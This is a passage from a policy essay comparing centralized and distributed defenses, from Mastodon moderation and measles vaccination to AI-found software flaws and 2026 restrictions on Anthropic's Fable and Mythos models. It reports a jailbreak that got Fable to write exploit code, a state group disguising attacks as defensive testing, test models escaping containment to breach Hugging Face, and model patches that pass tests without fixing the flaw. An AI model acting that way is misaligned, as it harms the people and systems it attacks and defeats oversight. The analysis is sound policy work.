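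Blocking a server works when the harm is unwanted contact. It works badly for child abuse images, because a server that tolerates them can keep sharing them with others like it. In July 2023 David Thiel and Renée DiResta of Stanford University searched posts on the 25 most popular Mastodon servers. Among about 325,000 posts over two days, they found 112 matches with known abuse images, the first within five minutes. Some of the images came from servers that others had already blocked or that operated under different laws.

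Most server administrators are volunteers without lawyers or scanning software, and large companies' tools were not built for them. Thiel and DiResta recommended scanning services that many servers could share. The nonprofit IFTAS built one but closed it in 2025 for lack of money. The distributed network needed the central list of known images but could not afford to connect to it.

### Who corrects the mistakes

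Each arrangement produces errors, and the main difference is who can find and reverse them. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's infected groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the picture as possible abuse, and the company closed his account, which held his email, contacts and family photographs. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore the account. The software was designed to detect new images, which would not be on any list of known ones, and no independent body could overrule Google's decision.

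Since then, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required large platforms to explain removals and let users take disputes to certified outside bodies. Meta also created an Oversight Board, which can reverse the company's decisions on individual posts. A user banned by a Mastodon administrator has no such appeal but can move to another server and keep reading most of the same people. Mild control by many small authorities can therefore need less formal accountability than mild control by one large company.

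The largest difference in China is that the public has no way to get blocking errors corrected. The British public got a bad entry removed from a blocking list in four days because the press could report it and the organization that made the entry cared about criticism. Chinese officials allow neither such reporting nor appeals, so their errors persist until the officials choose to correct them.

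### Does harsher control break sooner?

Coercion does not predict brittleness well in these cases. The Great Firewall is far more coercive than anything a platform does, and it has lasted. It lost some control in 2014 and 2020, and recovered from the 2014 loss within months. Crowd notes and volunteer servers are the least coercive arrangements, and they fail differently, by acting late, rarely or not at all.

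Within China, a narrower version of the claim holds up better. Blocking Instagram reduced its number of users but led millions of people to learn how to evade the wider censorship system. Officials seem to have gained more from slow pressure that few people noticed. If that is right, their new emphasis on fear could weaken the firewall by making every student aware that it blocks something. Fear could also strengthen the firewall, since Hobbs and Roberts expected evasion to rise only while people were unlikely to be punished for it.

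Like the old export rules on encryption, the firewall can also tolerate many leaks, because it only has to influence what most people do.

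## Where distributed defenses fail

Crowd-written notes and volunteer-run servers coerce almost nobody, but their responses often come late or not at all. Many distributed defenses have this problem, because each defender must supply its own effort while much of the benefit goes to others. How much the problem matters depends on how the separate efforts combine.

### Sums, minimums and maximums

A public good benefits people whether or not they helped to pay for it. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that some public goods depend on the smallest contribution and others on the largest. Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the idea to computer security and compared the three cases to walls defending a city.

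| Type of good | What protection depends on | Varian's wall |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The sum of all efforts | One wall that everybody helps to strengthen |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | A wall of uneven height, which attackers cross at the lowest point |
| Best shot | The largest effort | Several walls, of which only the highest matters |

Suppose that 100 companies rely on the same program, and that its security depends only on their total effort. A unit of effort costs $1,000, and after x units the chance that the program fails is e^−x. A working program is worth $10,000 to each company. A company that considers only itself will stop paying when 10,000 × e^−x = 1,000, because further effort would cost it more than it gains. By that point it has spent about $2,300, and the chance of failure is 10 percent. The other 99 companies then see no reason to add anything.

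The program is worth $1 million to the companies together, so as a group they would want to continue until 1,000,000 × e^−x = 1,000, when the chance of failure is 0.1 percent. That would cost about $6,900 in total, or $69 each. Because nobody organizes the payment, they accept a 10 percent chance of failure, which is a hundred times higher.

Now suppose that an attacker who gets into any one company can reach all the others, so everyone's security depends on the company that spends least. If the companies are alike, free riding disappears, because a company that cuts its spending also loses protection. Each spends $2,300, which is also the best amount for the group, as long as each trusts the others to do the same. But if a secure network is worth only $2,000 to one company, it will spend only about $690, and everyone will face a 50 percent chance of a break-in. The others gain nothing by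 spending more than that. They could pay the company about $810 to raise its spending to $2,300, but only if they knew which company it was.

Varian shows that when defenders' costs differ, adding more of them makes a system more reliable if its security depends on their total effort, but less reliable if it depends on the weakest defender. Critics of nonproliferation like distributed defense because no single failure exposes everyone, but a weakest-link system may be brittle even with thousands of defenders.

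Hirshleifer found that people underprovide best-shot goods the most, because everyone waits for somebody else to act. In Varian's simpler model, people underprovide them no more than total-effort goods, but experiments support Hirshleifer. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the least free riding in weakest-link games and the most in best-shot games.

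Varian also worked out which legal rules would make the defenders do enough. In the total-effort case, the law should charge the cost of a failure to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. That doesn't work for a weakest-link system, where everyone has to make an effort, so a court has to set a standard of care and make anyone who falls below it pay for the damage. A weakest-link defense may therefore need some compulsion, applied to every defender.

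### When almost everyone must take part

Vaccination stops measles outbreaks only when enough people are immune. In a population with no immunity, one person with measles infects about 15 others. If a share p of the population is immune, that person infects about 15 × (1 − p). An outbreak dies out when this number is below 1, so p has to exceed 14/15, or about 93 percent.

Two doses of the measles vaccine protect about 97 percent of the people who get them, so about 96 percent of people need both doses to keep the disease from spreading. That leaves room for only about 4 percent who can't have the vaccine or don't want it. A high national average is not enough if refusals cluster. In a school where 80 percent of children have had both doses, the first child with measles would infect more than three others, even if the rest of the country were fully vaccinated.

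In 2025 measles spread through part of West Texas, including a county where only about 82 percent of kindergartners had received the vaccine. More than 750 people in the state fell ill, and two children died. Texas lets parents refuse school vaccines for reasons of conscience.

California allowed similar refusals until an outbreak began at Disneyland in December 2014, after which it passed a law abolishing exemptions for personal beliefs. The share of kindergartners with all required vaccines rose from about 90 percent in the 2014 school year to almost 96 percent two years later, although part of the rise came before the law took effect. Some doctors then wrote more medical exemptions, and in 2019 the state tightened the rules for those too. Critics of central control expect officials to demand more as people find ways around a rule, and California's officials did so to maintain a distributed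 defense.

A school vaccination mandate binds far more people than a control on uranium enrichment does, but measles vaccination is much less brittle than a single chokepoint. Outbreaks can grow when coverage falls slightly below the herd immunity threshold, but vaccinated children keep most of their protection.

### Patching software in 2026

Software security combines several of these patterns. Finding a flaw and writing a fix are both best-shot goods, because one person's work can serve every user. But each organization has to install the fix itself, and on a connected network the slowest can endanger the others.

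AI has made finding flaws much easier. Researchers and companies published 5,045 flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to Google figures reported in *Google* (Greig 2026). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen 2026) gives one count of 100,222 for the year as of November 13 and another of 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

Attackers have exploited about 1.4 percent of the recorded flaws, and that share has stayed stable, so if the number of recorded flaws doubles, the number exploited does too. Google, which evidently counts more narrowly, found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Its researchers attribute the increase mainly to faster use of known flaws. Attackers are getting better at using AI to work out what a fix repairs and attack organizations that haven't installed it. Publishing a fix therefore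 puts organizations that are slow to install it at greater risk, even though it protects those that install it quickly.

Fixes have not kept pace with discoveries. In April Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to the maintainers of open-source programs, many of them volunteers, and publishes a ledger of its findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes a critical count of the ledger by the researcher Patrick Garrity, who found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026), Garrity calculates that Anthropic's total findings grew by 11,813 between early September and early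 November, while the number marked fixed grew by 15.

Anthropic (2026) gives a better figure on its own dashboard, which shows that maintainers had fixed 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported to 680 projects. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen 2026) explains that the 629 include every flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, even if the maintainer never answered the report, while the 217 include only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. It also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, and that neither figure includes repairs that companies such as Microsoft make quietly to their own products.

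Even by Anthropic's figure, maintainers have fixed only about one in eight reported flaws. Many of the reports are recent, so the share will probably rise. But Anthropic says a released fix may not be widely installed, so counting fixes may overstate how many users are protected.

Too few people are available to check the flaws that AI models find. In October Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which the company had reviewed about 6,000. It has sent some unreviewed reports directly to maintainers who asked for them. Anthropic sent 45 reports to Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a free data-transfer program built into a huge number of devices. By early November he and his tools had gone through 34. Nineteen were not security flaws, six were minor, and nine still needed a decision. Few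 curl users help with this work, though all of them benefit from it.

AI may eventually write the fixes too. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. The models rarely closed every route of attack without changing how the program behaved. Often they repaired only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that passed the tests but left the cause in place. Because these were hard cases and stronger models have come out since the study began in May 2026, the results are weak evidence about routine repairs or the newest models' abilities.

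Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers combine hacking software with cheap open models, but the agency stressed that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the agency believes good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

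If the agency is right, the defense works and too few organizations use it. That partly supports Kapoor and Narayanan, because a society could stop most of these attacks without restricting anyone's access to AI. It also supports their opponents, who doubt that thousands of organizations will do the work. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed. Varian's model predicts this underinvestment when each organization counts only its own losses. A legal duty to install urgent fixes might help, but it would make the defense more coercive. The agency's judgment may also not hold for long, since in December it described the offensive abilities of the latest AI as a "major step change".

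### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Patching assumes that defenders could keep up if they tried. Bostrom considered what would follow from a technology against which they couldn't. His argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* has roughly these steps:

1. If people keep inventing things, they may discover a technology that makes mass destruction cheap and easy.
2. Among billions of people, a few would use it, even at great cost to themselves.
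3. Nobody can make the world forget a discovery.
4. Police can't reliably stop people before they act, and no authority can make every state cooperate.
5. Such a technology would therefore almost certainly lead to the devastation of civilization, unless governments acquired the powers they lack in step 4.

He defines devastation as a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people or the loss of half the world's economic output for more than a decade.

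To support the first step, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white or gray, meaning beneficial or mixed. Nobody has drawn a black one, which would by default destroy the civilization that drew it, but he thinks this was partly luck. Before physicists discovered how to split the atom, they couldn't have known that a bomb would need material that is very hard to make. If a piece of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough, any angry person could have destroyed a city. The example shows that an easy weapon is conceivable, but not that one exists or how likely somebody is to find it.

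The second step is easier to support. If only one person in ten million wanted to use such a weapon, that would be about 800 people worldwide. Police who caught 99 percent of them in time would still miss eight.

The third step is strong for anything that can be copied. Bostrom thinks governments should try to slow dangerous research and speed up protective research, but doubts that they could hold back every dangerous discovery indefinitely.

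The fourth and fifth steps involve two separate powers. Preventive policing is the ability to watch people closely enough to stop almost any of them before they act. For example, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones that sends recordings to computers, which alert human officers to suspicious behavior. He estimates this would cost roughly 1 percent of the world's income.

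Global governance would deal with dangers from states, since some weapons might reward whoever strikes first, and some activities might benefit each country while ruining all of them together. Preventive policing also needs global governance, because the world's police forces would be a weakest-link defense, and dangerous people could work in any country that didn't watch its residents.

Bostrom did not claim that the world is vulnerable in this sense, and he acknowledged that such powers could make tyranny more likely. His conclusion depends on a black ball existing and on defenders having no good answer to it.

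### Cheap attacks and concentrated power

A technology is offense-dominant if causing harm with it is much cheaper than preventing the harm. Varian's model of a contest between an attacker and a defender makes this comparison more exact. It divides each side's cost per unit of effort by what the attacker could gain or the defender could lose. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to do everything possible and the attacker keeps pushing. Cheaper weapons lower the attacker's ratio. A fanatic's ratio is also low because he would give anything to succeed, which makes him hard to deter.

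Barnett and Scher (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they doubt Buterin's program of defensive acceleration because they think biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. An attacker can also choose the least protected target or release two diseases at once, while the defenders have to prepare for every possibility.

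Some supporters of strict control go further and argue that concentrated power is a lesser danger than wide access to a weapon that nobody can defend against. If many people can obtain such a weapon, they argue, somebody will eventually use it and everyone may die, whereas people will survive if one government or a pair of cooperating governments monopolizes it, though they may be unable to remove their rulers. These supporters add that advanced AI could produce so much wealth that even selfish rulers could keep everyone comfortable at little cost, and that governments could divide authority over the weapon among many officials, as they do with nuclear weapons, so that no small group could use it alone.

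The first part of this argument is hard to answer if the weapon exists. The reassurances are weaker. A comfortable life that depends on a ruler's generosity ends when the ruler changes his mind, and dividing authority among officials protects people from a rogue general but not from a government united against them. A government that can find one person building a bomb in a basement can also find one person organizing a strike. Barnett and Scher, who favor strong controls, rate an American national AI project as having a low risk of misuse by malicious groups but a high risk of locking in a bad regime. They rate the lock-in risk of the international halt they prefer as middling.

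Officials can also be wrong about which technologies are offense-dominant. The old export controls on encryption left many ordinary people and companies with weaker defenses by restricting a technology that has mainly protected them. AI that finds software flaws is hard to classify today. It helps both attackers and maintainers who have time to use it, so its effect depends on who acts first. Failing to restrict an offense-dominant technology can be a worse mistake than restricting a defensive one, because a government can lift an unnecessary ban but can't recall a design that has been widely copied. This is a good reason for caution before publishing, but it also tempts officials to call everything dangerous.

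Another reply is that governments can often guard the physical steps of an attack without controlling knowledge, as with the screening of DNA orders. But an attacker can look for the supplier with the loosest checks. The industry group whose members promise to screen DNA orders has estimated that they hold about 80 percent of the market, so a law covering the other suppliers would help.

Guarding physical steps works only while an attack needs unusual goods and takes long enough for someone to notice and intervene. If anyone could make a dangerous pathogen quickly with ordinary kitchen equipment, there would be no physical step left to guard, and Bostrom's case for watching everyone would be much stronger. Biological weapons don't seem to have reached that point.

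### Conditions for distributed defense

Distributed defense works best when a breach does little damage elsewhere and those who pay for protection get most of its benefit. Card fraud meets both conditions, since banks bear most of the losses and one stolen number exposes only one account.

If a breach at one defender can spread to others, someone has to set and enforce a minimum standard, or pay the defenders who lag behind to catch up. If one defender's work can serve everyone, as with a vaccine or a repair to shared software, a government or a large company may need to pay for it, because each user will wait for another to do so. Both remedies require an authority with money or legal power, but neither requires control over who can obtain the technology.

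Defenders also have to learn from attacks and repair the damage before the next one, and their defenses must not all share a flaw. Whether these conditions hold depends most on the kind of harm.

| Harm | Does it stay where it starts? | Who has a reason to pay for protection? | Can society recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | Mostly | Banks | Yes |
| Attacks on shared software | Often not | Each user, but only for its own losses | Usually |
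| Measles | Only where almost everyone is immune | Parents, governments | Yes, but some children die |
| Engineered pandemic | No | Mainly governments | Perhaps not |

Clean indoor air, stockpiled masks and fast vaccine production would still save many lives in an engineered pandemic. Most of these defenses would also work against a natural pandemic, so governments have a reason to build them even if nobody ever engineers one. But they limit an outbreak after it has begun, and a severe one could kill millions before they took full effect. The case for also restricting access to DNA and equipment is therefore much stronger for pandemics than the case for similar controls is for software flaws, where defenders usually have time to try again after a defense fails.

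## Restrictions on access to AI models

In 2026, first a company and then a government restricted access to AI models because of their skill at finding software flaws. In April, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, could find and exploit previously unknown flaws. Under Project Glasswing, it released the model only to a fixed group of companies that run critical infrastructure, so that they could repair their own software before attackers had a similar tool. According to *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), an essay from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, the announcement alarmed the Trump administration, which until then had mostly left AI companies alone. On June 2, the president ordered federal screening of selected advanced models for up to 30 days before release.

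On June 9 Anthropic released two products built on the same model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check for requests or answers that could help a hacker. When a classifier flags one, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it kept customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse.

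Fable's safeguards were a deliberate chokepoint that gave Anthropic both of the powers Farrell and Newman describe, to cut users off and to monitor them. At first, one safeguard also weakened Fable's answers, without notice, for users who seemed to be training rival models on its output, a practice called distillation. AI researchers objected, and on June 11 Anthropic apologized and made the safeguard visible.

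### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic received an export-control order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order required the company to cut off access to two of its AI models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

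The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

On June 26 the government let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, reports that in exchange Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government.

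### The government's reasons and the suspicion of politics

The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used prompts that got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

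Anthropic repeated the test on other models. Several less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same exploit code, even its own small model, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this result. If it is correct, the order withheld an ability that anyone could already get by downloading an open-weight model.

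The government still had some reason to worry. Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using hacking abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release. Amazon's researchers had got past some of those safeguards within three days. Officials could not yet know how much further the technique would go, and Anthropic had said publicly that somebody would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior.

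Stimson's essay raises the suspicion of a political motive. Anthropic had recently clashed in public with the administration over the military's use of its models, and the essay warns that export controls can discipline a company as well as protect the public. Leicht and Phillips-Robins had similar doubts about how the government decided which models to approve. Both arguments rest on timing and reported hostility, without direct evidence of what officials intended. The alarm also came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, which makes a simple vendetta less likely. But because the government gave no reasons, a vendetta is very hard to rule out.

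### Cutting off allies

The order met all three of Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria for coercion. It guarded against a harm that had not happened, it burdened people who had done nothing wrong, and officials imposed it by letter, without new legislation or a public explanation. Anthropic wrote that Fable had reached hundreds of millions of people.

Woodward and Rogoyski stress the effect on allies, whose companies and government offices lost access without warning. They conclude that access to the best American models is a privilege that Washington can withdraw within days, whatever its alliances. That possibility is a security risk for a country that relies on such models to defend its hospitals or power grid. According to Stimson's essay, some countries are likely to turn to Chinese models as a result.

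A more precisely targeted order might have meant more surveillance. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider internal controls that check users' nationality. With such checks, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans in June, but it would have had to collect proof of nationality from every user.

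The order came close to authoritarian control, especially for foreigners, who had no vote in the United States and no way to appeal. But it lasted only 18 days and ended after negotiations with a company that had lawyers, publicity and many American customers. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that was transparent, fair and set out in law.

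### What failed in June

The order was too blunt to keep. It failed closed, like the airport checkpoint in Seattle, because one finding shut nearly everyone out.

The criticism that access controls are brittle fits Fable's own safeguards more closely. A universal jailbreak, once published, would work for everyone, as DeCSS did for DVDs. But Fable runs on servers that Anthropic controls, so the company can repair a broken safeguard for all users at once. By June 30 it had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It also interrupted more harmless coding and debugging.

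In mid-June, while Fable was offline, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model called GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes it as rivaling Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at working independently, for about half the cost. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing center, rated it lower. In its tests, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from December 2025 in general ability and one from February 2026 in hacking ability. GLM-5.2 was therefore no substitute for Mythos, but it was probably good enough for the kind of task in Amazon's report.

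### Testing Kimi K3

On July 16 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its parameters by July 27. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested the model before then, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the results of two tests.

ExploitBench measures how far a model can get toward turning 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the worst outcome for a victim, in which the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

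In the other test, each model attacked a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Attempts completed, out of 10 | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 |

The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 was significantly behind the leaders but could attack a small, weakly defended company on its own if someone gave it a way into the network. Real companies may be harder targets because the simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for actions that would set off alarms, and a route its designers had deliberately included. Kimi K3's overall score is also uncertain because it came from ExploitBench alone.

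The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on, while the safeguards on Kimi K3, an open model, did not stop it from attempting attacks. For a criminal, the gap in usefulness between the open and closed models may therefore be smaller than the gap in scores.

### How much time the gap gives

Restricting a closed model can keep an ability from attackers only until somebody publishes an open-weight model with the same ability. Several groups have estimated how long that takes. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open models with earlier closed ones on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight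 models* gives estimates of general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at the length of the tasks that models can complete. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open models took to reach scores closed models had already achieved.

| Estimate | Published | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
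| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Earlier top scores | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |

These estimates do not show a clear trend. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from a range of 6 to 10 months during most of 2025, but Lee and Barry's later figure is near the top of AISI's new range. The two estimates come from different tests, so the gap may not have widened. Either way, the gap in hacking seems somewhat longer than the gap in general ability.

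The averages may also hide sudden jumps. AISI described Mythos and GPT-5.5, both from April, as among the largest advances in hacking ability it had seen, and warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would match them on the usual schedule. Z.ai launched a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August. If Lee and Barry's gap is counted back from that launch, GLM-5.3 only matched the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos.

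Z.ai's own figures were more favorable to GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the model scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, which beat Fable 5's score, but it trailed Fable on ExploitBench. If Z.ai tested the public version of Fable, some of GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym may come from Fable's safeguards, which route suspicious requests to an older model.

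A model's cost matters as well as its ability. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus, which may make up for the difference.

### The case for releasing slowly

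Even four months can be useful, because attackers cannot later exploit a flaw that a company has already fixed. Stimson's essay opposes access limits as a long-term policy but concedes that a temporary one may have been right for Mythos. Companies such as Mozilla used the time to fix their own products, but most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to volunteer maintainers were still unfixed in November.

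Closed access also lets a developer see misuse and stop it. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to spy on about thirty organizations. The attackers disguised their requests as defensive testing, and the model did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Anthropic banned the accounts. If the group had run an open model on its own machines, nobody could have cut off its access. AISI likewise notes that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models and that nobody can recall the copies.

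Z.ai tried a small version of the same approach. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it withheld GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks while selected security companies tested the model, then published them. Two weeks is enough to repair a few urgent flaws. In October, researchers at Epoch AI used the published model to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's programmers post these fixes publicly before the updated browser reaches users. The attacks could compromise a user who clicked one link.

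Defenders need capable models, and safeguards can get in their way. In July, OpenAI was testing models with reduced safeguards in an environment that it believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. When Hugging Face investigated, American models refused to help because the work looked like hacking, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead. Woodward and Rogoyski see the break-in as a failure of containment. Rules about who may buy a model would not have prevented it, since OpenAI was running its own models.

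People disagree about what this episode proves. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, believes a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, calls that overstated, arguing that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. His argument is strongest for organizations that already struggle to install ordinary updates, while Delangue's is stronger for companies like his own, whose skilled staff can put a new model to work immediately.

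By September, Anthropic was routinely releasing models in pairs. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that anyone could use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 was still restricted to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. This restriction is milder than the June order because most customers keep most of the model's abilities and can switch to a competitor. But it lets a private company decide which defenders get the best tools.

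Critics also fear that access limits crowd out spending on defense. Stimson's essay points out that the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, while tightening control over models. The two policies fit together badly, but the administration had wanted a smaller CISA well before Mythos appeared, so the cut is poor evidence that the limits caused it.

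### Chips are harder to copy

Unlike limits on Fable or Mythos, export controls on AI chips are mainly meant to keep China and a few other countries from building the largest AI systems, which is a frontier target in Toner's terms. Woodward and Rogoyski cite evidence that the cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, so only a few governments and companies can afford to build one.

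Chip controls are porous, but chips cannot be copied, so someone who smuggles a thousand of them has to take the same risk again to get more.

Smuggling is common enough to matter. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Colossus, one of the largest AI data centers to open that year, started with 100,000. The smuggled chips went to many buyers, so they probably did not end up in a single data center of that size, but at the upper end of the range they would have been a serious leak.

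Jensen Huang, the CEO of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence that anyone was diverting its chips. On December 3, 2026, he told a Senate hearing that he now believed smugglers were moving computers that contain them, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company. His change of view makes it hard to deny that smuggling happens, but does not help establish how many chips are involved.

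The greater difficulty is that a model trained on those chips can be copied. If a Chinese company gets enough chips for one large training run, by whatever means, and publishes the model, people everywhere can use it. Distillation may also let companies make do with fewer chips. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. The committee's leaders regard Chinese models as a threat and compare them to Huawei equipment, so they have a motive to play down Chinese engineering. But if they are even partly right, Chinese companies are gaining some of the advantage that chip controls protect by using the models that American companies sell.

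The short gap between Chinese and American models does not prove that chip controls have failed, because nobody knows how short the gap would be without them. A porous control can reasonably aim to gain a few months at the frontier, but not to keep every dangerous ability out of reach.

### Bills in Congress

In August the administration seemed to be considering limits on open models, according to Axios. By September, Mozilla wrote, Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". Mozilla supports open models, but events since then are consistent with its account. The White House has a voluntary review of hacking risks for certain closed models, and The Next Web reports that it does not yet cover open ones. The review therefore omits the models that, unlike closed ones, nobody can withdraw after release.

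American companies already rely on Chinese open models, and the House committee found that much of this use is hard to track. Its recommendations combine central chokepoints with distributed defenses. The committee wants the United States to build a competitive open-weight model of its own, find out where Chinese models are running, share information about threats, strengthen defenses, and penalize companies that extract abilities from American models.

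Congress has not passed a law on access to advanced models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three main proposals as they stood on December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stricter state laws in place.

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
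| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, liability for harm to third parties, and possible limits on how fast abilities grow |

Any of these would give the power used in June a clearer legal basis, which is part of what Anthropic had asked for. The MONITOR Act is the most straightforward nonproliferation measure, since every advanced model would have to pass through one office. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would instead make developers pay for unintended harm they could have prevented. The act's evaluators might also notice failures inside a company that a review before release could miss, such as the one that let OpenAI's models reach Hugging Face.

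Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months. By every recent estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, they would by then have matched the closed models on sale today. Congress can do little to stop a Chinese company from publishing such open-weight models.
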